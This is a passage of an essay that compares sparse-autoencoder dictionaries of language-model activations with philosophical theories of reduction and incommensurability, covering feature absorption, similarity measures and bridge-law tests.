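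To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. Assuming it chose at random whenever it couldn't identify the latent, it identified about two-thirds of them.

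The decompositions are therefore informative, but the test is lenient. The four wrong options came from random latents, so the model usually had to tell Einstein from something unrelated, like rugby, and rarely from another famous German physicist, like Max Planck. Of the parts listed above, the capital E is the most likely to separate the two men, but it has nothing to do with their work. There are over a trillion ways to choose four meta-latents out of 2,304, so there are enough combinations to give each latent its own. But a distinct combination only labels a latent, which isn't enough to define it.

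The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. Suppose that "Einstein" is a typical latent with a direction of length 1, that the mean of all the directions is negligible, and that the remainder is perpendicular to the reconstruction. Then the reconstruction has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5547} \approx 0.74$ with the original, which passes the 0.7 threshold for a match. But the remainder is still $\sqrt{0.4453} \approx 0.67$ times as long as the direction that the parts are supposed to define.

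That vector could be noise from training, in which case the definition is better than the percentage suggests. It could contain further properties that a larger meta-SAE would find, such as relativity or early twentieth-century physics. Or it could be something specific to Einstein that the network uses to retrieve facts about only him, in which case the parts describe him but don't define him. An intervention could distinguish these possibilities. If $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is the sum of the parts and $\mathbf{r}$ the remainder, one can remove only the $\mathbf{r}$ component whenever the latent fires and see whether the model still completes sentences about Einstein correctly. Until someone does that, we can't infer the effects of removing the "Einstein" latent from the effects of removing its parts.

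The loss also runs in the wrong direction for Schaffner's model. Relativity, the reducing theory, is more accurate than Newton's, and the 0.5% is Newton's error. In the meta-SAE experiment, the reducing vocabulary is the one that loses information. Replacing "Einstein" with the sum of its parts gives at best a coarser version of the wide dictionary, not a correction of it. The decomposition may still be a good explanation of why the "Einstein" direction lies near those for scientists and Germany, but the 45% isn't the sort of discrepancy that Schaffner meant his revision to excuse.

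### Predicting the errors

Schaffner requires the corrected theory to indicate why the old one failed. This suggests a test for dictionaries that doesn't need a standard for "strongly analogous". A lossy map counts towards reduction if the reducing dictionary can be used to predict where the other one errs. The prediction has to be made before anyone looks at the errors, and without using the other dictionary's encoder. Otherwise decode-then-encode translation would pass automatically, because it contains that encoder and reproduces its quirks.

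For reconstruction, the GPT-2 dictionaries pass a modest version of this test. On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the error of the narrow dictionary, which lacks that latent, rises about twice as much as the wide one's. Since the wide dictionary's error also rises, these inputs are probably harder anyway, which leaves about half of the narrow one's increase for the missing latent to explain. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 unmatched latents. They had picked these latents by direction alone, so the higher error was a prediction that could have failed. Adding all of them to the narrow dictionary cuts its error by almost 10%, which closes roughly half of the gap between the two. The wide dictionary can thus explain a good part of where the narrow one fails.

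Absorption is a harder case, because the errors concern what a single latent means. *A is for Absorption* studies it with a spelling task in which Gemma 2 2B sees a few worked examples and then has to give the first letter of a new word. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to recognise each letter, and compared it with the best-matching latent in a large set of published SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probe. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, the latent for words that begin with S reached an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

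They then tested whether the second latent was signaling "begins with S" in place of the general latent. Its cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the begins-with-S direction. Removing it changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. After they took out its component along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

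To count such cases, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter stayed off. They called a case absorption if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). They then divided the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. This rate is probably too low, since it misses cases where the main latents only weaken and cases where absorption is spread across several latents. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates. With a similar method, Bussmann and colleagues found a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents, and 0.05 for a nested one. A rate of 0.49 is too high to treat "fires on words that begin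 with S" as a law with a few exceptions.

Could a researcher have predicted the exceptions from a dictionary? Suppose that a narrow dictionary has an intact general latent, whose activation $a$ measures how much of a direction $\mathbf{e}_g$ is present. The wide dictionary has a general latent with the same direction and activation $z_g$, along with many specific latents. The obvious bridge law is $a = z_g$. If the wide dictionary reconstructs the activation vector well, and all directions have length 1, then adding up everything it contributes along $\mathbf{e}_g$ gives, apart from the biases,

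$$a \approx z_g + \sum_{k \ne g} z_k\,(\mathbf{e}_k \cdot \mathbf{e}_g) .$$

The sum on the right is the error of the obvious bridge law. It involves no activations from the narrow dictionary, so a researcher can compute it in advance. It should be large for "short" and close to zero for most other words.

The toy models in *A is for Absorption*, in which a specific feature always or usually occurs with a general one, allow a check because the paper prints a few sample activations. In the samples below, the specific feature has strength 1. If the direction of its latent has length 1, a latent activation of $z$ must include $\sqrt{z^2 - 1}$ of the general direction.

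| True strength of general feature | Activation of specific latent | Activation of general latent | General latent plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The last row comes from a separate SAE, trained on data in which the specific feature sometimes occurs alone. The general latent by itself is badly wrong in every row, but the corrected sum is never off by more than 0.02. This is very close to what Schaffner wanted, because the corrected law is more accurate than the original and explains why the original fails when the specific latent fires and works otherwise.

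The same paper's proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty also contains something like a controlled parameter. The proof uses a family of SAEs indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, all of which reconstruct perfectly. When both features are present, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the simple law is exact, and its error grows in step with $\delta$, much as Newton's error grows with speed. But the combined activation of the two latents on those inputs is $2 - \delta$, so training with a sparsity penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1, away from the regime in which the simple law holds. In the proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer as $\delta$ rises, but fixing its length doesn't change the conclusion, for the same reason that one "blue square" latent had a lower sparsity penalty than "blue" and "square" together.

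The evidence from real dictionaries is weaker. The figures for "short" fit the corrected law, since a fifth of the cosine times five times the activation gives about what the general latent would have contributed. But the researchers found that exception in the opposite order, first using a probe trained on labelled words to find where the general latent was inactive, and then looking for the latent responsible. Both latents also belong to the same dictionary, so the experiment doesn't test translation between dictionaries.

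Bussmann and colleagues describe two dictionaries trained on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names, including Lily and Sue. In the dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", and separate latents for Lily and Sue have taken over those names. Comparing the two dictionaries on the same text reveals such exceptions only after they occur. They can't be predicted from the narrow dictionary's latent, which fires on Lily as it does on other girls' names. Predicting them requires the wide dictionary, which has a Lily latent whose direction should overlap with the one for female words.

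Relying on overlap alone would produce many false alarms. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. If latent directions were random, around 1,900 of 16,384 would exceed the 0.025 cut-off by chance. The "short" latent, at 0.12, would stand out. But *A is for Absorption* puts most absorbing latents between 0.05 and 0.15, and about 130 random directions would exceed 0.05. Multiplying by the activation, as the corrected law does, should remove many of these false alarms, though we can't tell from the toy models how many.

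A proper test would start with a narrow dictionary's latent for words that begin with S and its nearest counterpart in a wide dictionary. Before running either latent, the researcher would use the wide dictionary's other latents to list the S-words on which the counterpart should activate weakly or not at all. The researcher would then run both latents on the listed words and on a matched set of other S-words. The list would also have to predict these failures better than word frequency alone, because common words are more likely to have latents of their own.

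## When is a match between latents only a correlation?

A bridge law can predict a latent's activation almost perfectly, exceptions included, and still fail to support a reduction. Lawrence Sklar gave a physical example in 1967. By the Wiedemann–Franz law, the thermal conductivity $\kappa$ of a metal and its electrical conductivity $\sigma$ satisfy

$$\kappa = L\sigma T ,$$

where $T$ is absolute temperature and $L$ has nearly the same value for most metals. Anyone who has measured one conductivity can calculate the other. Yet nobody thinks that the theory of heat conduction reduces to the theory of electrical conduction, or the reverse. The electrons that carry charge through a metal also carry most of the heat, and a theory of electrons explains both.

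### What a bridge law has to assert

Nagel allowed three kinds of link between the terms of two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific reduction. A link may hold because of what the terms mean, because scientists have stipulated it, or as a matter of fact. The law $\langle E\rangle = \tfrac32 kT$ doesn't follow from what its terms mean, since people talked about temperature long before they knew about molecules. Physicists could stipulate it as a convention for using $T$. But if they measure temperature with a thermometer and molecular speeds independently, the law is a factual claim that the measurements could contradict.

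Links between dictionaries can also be of any of these kinds. The label "base64 digits" implies "base64" by meaning, but that links the labels, not the latents. A *crosscoder*, a joint SAE for several sets of activations, links them by convention. It sums the outputs of several encoders and uses the result as the code for all the sets, so the codes agree by design. Decode-then-encode translation is also close to a convention, because it computes $A$'s latents from the definition of $A$'s encoder. Rosaler similarly describes the bridge maps in his account as analytic. A factual link requires two independently computed activations that could have disagreed.

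Philosophers disagree about what a factual bridge law must assert. Sklar, and Robert Causey in the 1970s, thought it must assert an identity, such as that the temperature of a gas *is* its mean kinetic energy, up to a constant. If two distinct properties always occur together, we can ask why, but we don't need to explain why water always accompanies H₂O, because they are the same thing. In 1998 Kim used this point against Nagel's model. If we derive the laws of pain from neurophysiology using a bridge law that says pain occurs exactly when a certain brain state does, the derivation assumes the correlation we most wanted to explain.

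Defenders of Nagel reply that his model requires a valid derivation, not identities, and the step from $pV = \tfrac23 N\langle E\rangle$ to $pV = NkT$ is valid as long as the two quantities are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues among those who accept lawful correlations as bridge laws. It also reports that Nagel, in 1970, allowed bridge laws to state either identities of properties or lawful relations between the things their terms apply to. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* holds that bridge principles are not laws of nature, because they only relate the concepts of two theories, but that they must be nomologically necessary, meaning roughly that they hold in every case the laws of nature permit. A defender can therefore grant that Kim's question is good and still deny that a reduction has to answer it.

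For dictionaries, the weaker requirement of lawful correlation is more useful than identity. Two latents from separately trained dictionaries are almost never identical, so requiring identity would rule out nearly every reduction in advance. Lawful correlation is still a substantial requirement. In discussing one of Kim's arguments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a contingent bridge law lets us replace mental terms with physical ones in a claim about what must be true. Claims about removing latents raise a similar problem, because they concern conditions that no text produces.

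### Three measures of likeness

Two of the three measures are already familiar: decoder similarity, which is the cosine $s_{jk} = \mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_k$ when all directions have length 1, and the activation similarity $\rho_{jk}$ that sets the costs of a transport plan. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as

$$\chi_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\cdot\Delta'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta'_k\rVert^2}} .$$

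Here $\Delta_j = F(\mathbf{x} - a_j\mathbf{d}_j) - F(\mathbf{x})$ is again the effect of removing latent $j$ of $A$, and $\Delta'_k$ is the corresponding effect for latent $k$ of $B$. Each measure is a kind of cosine. Decoder similarity compares two directions, activation similarity compares two lists of activations with one entry per input, and causal similarity compares two lists of output changes. Computing the first requires only the dictionaries, the second also requires a body of text, and the third requires both of these and the rest of the network.

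Exact reconstruction doesn't tie decoder similarity to activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example in which two latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Both represent a single feature of varying strength, one at strengths up to 2 and the other above 2. On four inputs of strength 1, 1, 3 and 3, their activations are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3,3)$, so the product is zero on every input. A ReLU encoder couldn't switch a latent off merely because the feature got stronger, but it can do so when the context changes. The letters latent in one dictionary and the digits latent in another could therefore share a direction and never fire together.

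The opposite case is the earlier pair of perpendicular features that always occur at equal strength, with one latent for each. On four inputs, both latents might have activations $(1,2,2,3)$. If each encoder responds only to its own feature's direction, then when we subtract the second feature from the activation vector, the second latent stops firing and the first is unaffected. "The first latent fires if and only if the second does" is true of all text in this example but false under this intervention, so it is not the kind of necessary link that a bridge law needs.

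Causal similarity depends on both of the others, though not directly on the cosine. For a small removal, the output changes by about $-a_j\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j$, where the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. If $\mathbf{J}$ is the same for every input, it can come outside the averages, and

$$\chi_{jk} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j z_k]\;(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j)\cdot(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{e}_k)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}\;\lVert\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{J}\mathbf{e}_k\rVert} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{J}\mathbf{e}_k) .$$

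To first order, causal similarity is activation similarity times the cosine of the *transformed* directions. Suppose $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{e} = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that the ordinary cosine is 0.6, and let the activation similarity be 0.5. If later layers shrink the second coordinate to a tenth, the transformed directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.08)$, with a cosine of 0.99, and the causal similarity is about 0.50. If later layers shrink the first coordinate instead, the same two dictionaries give a transformed cosine of 0.07 and a causal similarity of about 0.04.

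Suvorikova and colleagues also construct a pair with nearly parallel directions and opposite effects. The directions are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, scaled to length 1, and the first coordinate has no effect on later layers. The table compares this pair with the earlier extremes, using a constant Jacobian throughout.

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
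|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never fire together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular, always fire together, later layers add the two coordinates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly parallel, always fire together, later layers read only the difference | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The last pair would easily pass a cosine threshold of 0.7, and both latents fire on exactly the same text, yet removing one has the opposite effect of removing the other. But this reversal requires an unusual network, one that is less than a tenth as sensitive to what the two latents share as to what separates them. If later layers multiply the shared coordinate by $s$ and leave the other unchanged, the transformed cosine is $(s^2 - 0.01)/(s^2 + 0.01)$, which is negative only when $s$ is below 0.1.

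Since no cosine exceeds 1, the formula also implies that causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity in size. Researchers could use this bound to discard latents that rarely fire together, but they would also discard good parts of a split. The broad base64 latent and its three parts share a direction, so their causal similarity equals their activation similarity, at 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Wherever digits occur, removing the digits latent has exactly the same effect as removing the broad latent. Its score is only 0.55 because of the inputs where digits don't occur. The sum of the three parts has a causal similarity of 1 with the broad latent.

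The first-order formula is less reliable for latents that fire strongly, because the bound on its error grows with the square of the activation. Knowing the curvature at the starting point isn't enough to determine the error. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example $F(x) = x + Kx^3$, which has slope 1 and no curvature at $x = 0$. Removing a latent with activation 1 moves $x$ from 0 to −1. The formula predicts a change of −1, but the true change is $-1-K$, which is −2 when $K = 1$ and +1 when $K = -2$. If the bridge law concerns removals, researchers should remove the latents and measure the effects rather than infer them from derivatives.

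### The same dictionaries on different texts

Activation and causal similarity are averages over inputs, so they can change when the text changes, even if the dictionaries don't. In the earlier example of absorption, "short" accounted for 20% of the energy of the general latent for words that begin with S, and that latent's activation similarity with its counterpart was $\sqrt{1-0.2}$, or 0.89. In a set of clothing reviews where "short" accounted for 60% of the energy, the similarity would fall to $\sqrt{1-0.6}$, or 0.63. The latents would no longer match at a threshold of 0.7, but the rule that they are equal except on "short" would still hold.

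Suvorikova and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in five SAEs of TinyStories-1M. The SAEs were trained with the same settings on the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers compared them on 768 story openings about animals and 768 about families, none used in training. The average cost of the transport plan between two dictionaries was 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on families, a difference of 0.026, or 2.6% (95% interval 0.023 to 0.030). All ten pairs matched less well on families, as did all 190 pairs when the researchers trained 20 SAEs.

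The researchers attributed 64% of this difference to changes in the latents' energy weights, which have little to do with how well individual latents match, and 36% to changes in the latents' pairwise similarity. When they gave every latent equal weight, the difference was no longer statistically clear. The topic words made up 3.4% of the tokens, and excluding them left 78% of the difference, so it doesn't come only from latents for words like "mom".

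The result did not hold uniformly in larger models. The researchers repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160m and TinyStories-33M, with SAEs of widths 3,072 and 6,144. Pairwise similarities were again worse on families in GPT-2 and Pythia, but hardly changed in TinyStories-33M. The energy shifts sometimes increased the overall difference and sometimes reduced it. In GPT-2 at width 3,072, the changes in similarity and energy partly cancelled, so a small overall difference can be the sum of larger, opposing changes. With ten seeds at that width, the interval for the overall difference included zero in all three models.

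In the larger models, the dictionaries also matched worst on weakly active latents. Those that together held only 10% of the activation energy contributed 28–40% of the cost, while the most energetic latents, with 50% of the energy, contributed 16–29%. A map that looks good on average may therefore be poor for the weakly active latents, which include many of the specialised ones a researcher might want to translate.

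A regularity can depend on inputs and still be a law. The Wiedemann–Franz law holds well at room temperature and near absolute zero, but less well in between, where vibrations of the crystal impede the flow of heat more than that of charge. Physicists can state this restriction in terms of temperature and explain why it exists. "Stories about animals" is a much less satisfactory domain, because the researchers chose the topics from word lists and the difference in one small model doesn't reliably predict what happens in others. To treat a match between latents as a law with a restricted domain, we would need to know which property of the text determines where it holds, as the rule about "short" does in the toy example.

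### Translation without shared codes

In Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, we find two kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse. Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ be the activations of two networks for the same image. Dictionary $A$ has encoder $\mathbf{f}_A$ and decoder $D_A$, dictionary $B$ has $\mathbf{f}_B$ and $D_B$, and latents with the same number are supposed to be partners. *Translation* and *concept consistency* require, respectively,

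$$D_B(\mathbf{f}_A(\mathbf{x})) = \mathbf{y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{f}_A(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{f}_B(\mathbf{y}) .$$

Translation therefore means decoding one dictionary's code with the other's directions. Concept consistency means that the codes themselves are equal.

In theory, these conditions are equivalent if each dictionary reconstructs its own activations exactly and different codes always decode to different vectors. If the codes are equal, then $D_B(\mathbf{f}_A(\mathbf{x})) = D_B(\mathbf{f}_B(\mathbf{y})) = \mathbf{y}$, which is translation. Conversely, if $D_B$ decodes both codes to $\mathbf{y}$, the codes must be equal by the second assumption. That assumption is the weaker one, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions has many codes for some vectors. For example, a dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" can produce a blue square from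 one latent or from two.

Training can exploit this freedom. Suppose $A$ represents dogs with latent 5 and $B$ with latent 9. Training only for translation can put a second copy of the dog direction in $B$'s latent 5 and another in $A$'s latent 9. Each code then decodes correctly with the other dictionary's directions, but $A$ still uses latent 5 for dogs and $B$ still uses latent 9. Dhimoila and colleagues call this a local minimum because merging the copies would temporarily increase the loss.

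They tested the equivalence by training SAEs on ImageNet activations from three vision models, ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each SAE had eight times as many latents as the activation vectors had entries. To score translation, they measured how well translated activations matched the target network's own and supported its tasks. They also measured whether probes and interventions built from one dictionary's directions still worked with the other's. To score consistency, they trained a classifier on a few latents of one dictionary and applied it unchanged to the same-numbered latents of the other. They also chose latents to switch off in one dictionary and checked whether switching off the same-numbered latents in the other removed the same information. They call this set of tests InterVenchA. The cycle score measures how well activations survive translation into the other dictionary and back. A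 perfect score in each column is 1.

| Training objective in addition to reconstruction | Translation | Concept consistency | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 | 0.121 |
| Concept consistency | 0.055 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| Cycle consistency | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.390 |

Training for one kind of agreement barely produced the other. On synthetic data, training for consistency also produced translation, but training for translation did not produce consistency. With both objectives together, the vision SAEs scored 0.733 and 0.619. Training for consistency alone also lowered the score for the quality of the latents themselves from 0.913 to 0.576, which may be part of the reason translation failed.

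Separately trained dictionaries may have counterparts despite the near-zero scores in the first row, because an SAE's latents come in arbitrary order. Until someone matches the latents, latent 5 in one dictionary would resemble latent 5 in another only by chance. The other rows are more informative because training could have made the numbering agree in those cases.

Cycle consistency was a poor proxy for either kind of agreement, since it was highest where translation was poor and lowest where translation was best. In the same way, a bilingual dictionary that translates "dog" as "chat" and "cat" as "chien" recovers both words when translating back, although both translations are wrong. Dhimoila and colleagues prove something similar for linear maps, where one direction can scramble the code in any reversible way if the other direction unscrambles it. Oddly, training for cycle consistency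 lowered the cycle score, so the experiment doesn't show how a well-trained version would behave. But the high scores without any alignment reinforce the earlier doubt about using round trips to test for equivalence.

The results were no better when the researchers required only that the two sets of codes and activations have similar distributions. The scores were 0.012 for translation and 0.000 for consistency, and adding matched pairs for one example in a thousand raised them to 0.738 and 0.795. How often and how strongly latents fire evidently doesn't determine which latent corresponds to which. For two dictionaries of the same layer, matched pairs are readily available, since any text produces a code in both.

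The crosscoder results show that agreement by convention can mean little. A crosscoder scored 0.596 for translation and 0.794 for consistency with the summed code, but these scores fell to 0.319 and 0.000 when each encoder was used separately.

These experiments join different networks and rely on training that couples the dictionaries, so the figures don't apply to two SAEs trained separately on a single layer. The gap in the proof remains for those SAEs even though $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y}$, because the decoders can still turn different codes into the same vector. A map that preserves the reconstruction may therefore not preserve which latents represent what.

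### Firing reliably without the expected effect

A latent can also fire reliably without doing what its activations suggest. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied latents that fire when Gemma 2 2B starts to translate a sentence. They used four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. In each setting, they kept latents that fired strongly, fired on more than 60% of the examples, and moved the network's internal state in a nearly constant direction when removed. Between 42 and 83 latents passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four.

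The researchers then removed each of these 22 latents on 862 new examples, and in a separate run doubled its activation. They measured translation quality with COMET, a learned score that averaged between 63 and 68 before the interventions. A latent that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one latent did both in all four settings. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The same latent passed this test in all 23 language combinations they tried.

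They obtained a similar result with Gemma 3 4B, where 22 latents passed the search, coincidentally the same number as before, and one stood out, though less sharply. Six of the other 21 also had the expected signs in all eight tests, but their effects were mostly smaller. Another had large effects, but not all in the expected direction. Removing it lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, and doubling it lowered the score too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. This latent is clearly causally relevant, since the intervention shows that the network needs it in some way, but it isn't a switch for translation.

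The study tests recurrence across languages within one dictionary and doesn't match latents across dictionaries, so it is only indirectly relevant here. If firing in the right places is such a poor guide to what a single latent does, a researcher shouldn't infer that two matched latents have the same effect just because they fire in the same places.

### Telling a law from a coincidence

The easiest way to test a proposed bridge law is to try it on new text, chosen so that the latents should activate differently if their match is accidental. Suppose a researcher builds a map between two dictionaries from a collection of C programs, and it matches a latent for semicolons in one with a latent for program code in the other. More C programs would confirm the match, but a nineteenth-century novel would separate the latents because it contains semicolons and no code. Hu and colleagues recommend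 searching in this way for what remains invariant across conditions, and add that the stable unit may be larger than the one the researcher started with. A group of latents might therefore match reliably across texts even if single latents don't.

A match that holds on new text can still be a correlation like the Wiedemann–Franz law, which also holds for metals that nobody had tested when it was proposed. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by removing each latent in turn and comparing the changes in output on each input. Averages can mislead, since two removals may lower the model's accuracy by the same amount but spoil different predictions. Hu and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for a removal, to an extent that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean that the network has a substitute for the latent, so it's worth checking the layers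 immediately after the removal as well as the final output.

InterVenchA includes a kind of intervention, since it tests whether a set of latents chosen in one dictionary can be switched off in another with the same effect. But many of its scores measure what a separate classifier can still decode after the change. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and a classifier may decode information that the network does not use. These scores are therefore better evidence that matched latents carry the same information than that the network uses them in the same way.

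The most direct test is to put one latent in the other's place while the network runs. Remove latent $j$ of $A$ and add the contribution of its partner in $B$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a_j\mathbf{d}_j + c\,z_k\mathbf{e}_k ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that allows for differences of scale. A natural score compares the remaining disturbance with the effect of removing latent $j$ and putting nothing back:

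$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert F(\mathbf{x}') - F(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert F(\mathbf{x} - a_j\mathbf{d}_j) - F(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2} .$$

A perfect substitute scores 1, and one that is no better than nothing scores 0. The researcher should fit $c$ on one set of texts, calculate $S$ on another, and compare the result with the scores of substitutes that ought to fail, such as a random latent that fires equally often.

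If $F$ is a linear map plus a constant, the best choice of $c$ gives $S = \chi_{jk}^2$. A causal similarity of 0.7 then corresponds to a score of 0.49, so the substitute leaves about half of the disturbance in place. The three parts of the base64 latent individually score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as their shares of the energy. Substituting all three at once scores 1, even when $F$ isn't linear, because together they reproduce the broad latent's contribution exactly. Replacing a semicolon latent with its partner for program code might score well on C programs, but the score should drop sharply on the novel.

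## Could two decompositions be incommensurable?

Testing a bridge law by removal or substitution assumes that a latent has a candidate counterpart in the other dictionary. If it has none, Nagel's condition of connectability fails and the question of derivation does not arise. In 1962 Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn argued that this regularly happens when a new scientific theory replaces an old one. They called such theories *incommensurable*, after the mathematical term for lengths without a common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square.

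### From whole theories to clusters of terms

Nagel's model of reduction was one of Feyerabend's main targets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains, Feyerabend held that a theory's terms get their meaning from its principles, so rival theories with inconsistent principles are "deductively disjoint", meaning that nobody can deduce either theory, or its predictions, from the other. He thought "temperature", for example, means different things in kinetic theory and in thermodynamics. If he was right, Nagel's derivation of the gas law ends in a formula that only looks like the thermodynamic law, because its $T$ stands for a different concept.

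Kuhn's view changed more over the years than Feyerabend's. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces it from a contrast between whole scientific traditions to a claim about small clusters of interdefined terms. Feyerabend thought that every descriptive term changes meaning, including the words scientists use to report observations. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalls that he and Feyerabend both denied that one theory's vocabulary could supply definitions for *every* term of its rival, which still allows most terms to carry over.

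Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990) gives Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight" as an example of a cluster of terms that students can't learn one at a time, because the examples and laws that teach one term also use the others. Historians can learn an obsolete vocabulary in much the same way, but Kuhn insists that learning a language doesn't guarantee that you can translate it. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* argues that historians can and must interpret an old theory, but that they can't translate it and don't need to.

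In *The Road Since Structure* (1991), Kuhn later explained these failures by a rule about *kind terms*, roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an". Under this rule, two kind terms in one vocabulary may apply to the same thing only if one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". If people found a dog that was also a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word.

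The word "planet" shows how the rule blocks translation. Ptolemy counted the sun and Mars as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth and Mars but not the sun. The two classes overlap but neither includes the other, so a Ptolemaic astronomer can't just add the Copernican term. Kuhn also borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons, who observes that French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. A French speaker can truthfully describe any particular cat on a mat, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is.

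The broad base64 latent isn't a case of this kind, because its three partners together cover the same text it does. It would be one if the digits latent also fired on telephone numbers. "Letters, digits or encoded ASCII" would then cover text that the broad latent doesn't, just as *tapis* also covers carpets that English speakers wouldn't call mats.

### Whether latents may overlap

Latents within a single dictionary often break Kuhn's rule. "Blue" and "square" both fire on a blue square, and neither includes the other. Shi and colleagues describe an example from experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the dictionaries tested had some latents for a year's decade and others for its last digit. A year like 1987 belongs to both the 1980s and the years ending in 7. This overlap causes no incoherence because the decoder adds the contributions of all active latents.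 Latents are therefore more like adjectives than like the nouns Kuhn had in mind.

Something like Kuhn's rule does apply to latents that contribute the same direction on the same input, because the reconstruction then contains that direction twice. Training discourages this duplication within a dictionary but can't discourage it across dictionaries trained separately. When Bussmann and Leask added linked latents to a narrower dictionary, most of them made its reconstruction worse, which is roughly what Kuhn would predict for terms that overlap with terms already in use.

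Absorption can even reproduce the pattern of "planet". Suppose dictionary $A$ has a latent for words beginning with S that stays off for "short", and the corresponding latent in $B$ stays off for "small". Each covers a word that the other omits, and they otherwise agree. Each also belongs to a cluster, since understanding why $A$'s latent stays off for "short" requires knowing about the more specific latent that fires on that word instead.

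But this cluster can be translated, because latents come with amounts and directions. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the begins-with-S direction, shared by both general latents. If both dictionaries reconstruct S-words well, and only the latents just mentioned contribute along $\mathbf{g}$, then

$$a_{\text{S}} + a_{\text{short}}\,(\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}\cdot\mathbf{g}) \approx z_{\text{S}} + z_{\text{small}}\,(\mathbf{e}_{\text{small}}\cdot\mathbf{g}) .$$

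On "short", the contribution comes from the specific latent in $A$ and the general latent in $B$. On "small", it is the reverse. The total is the same in both dictionaries, so a researcher can translate a claim about how strongly a layer represents "begins with S" even though no single latent in either dictionary matches one in the other. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers had no comparable total that stayed the same when the sun and the earth changed places in the classification.

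### Latents without a counterpart

The GPT-2 dictionary of width 1,536 has 657 latents that resemble nothing in the dictionary of width 768. These are an easier case than latents that partly overlap with existing ones, though they look like the best evidence for incommensurability. Kuhn's problem arises when a foreign term overlaps with terms already in use, and a latent with no counterpart has little to overlap with.

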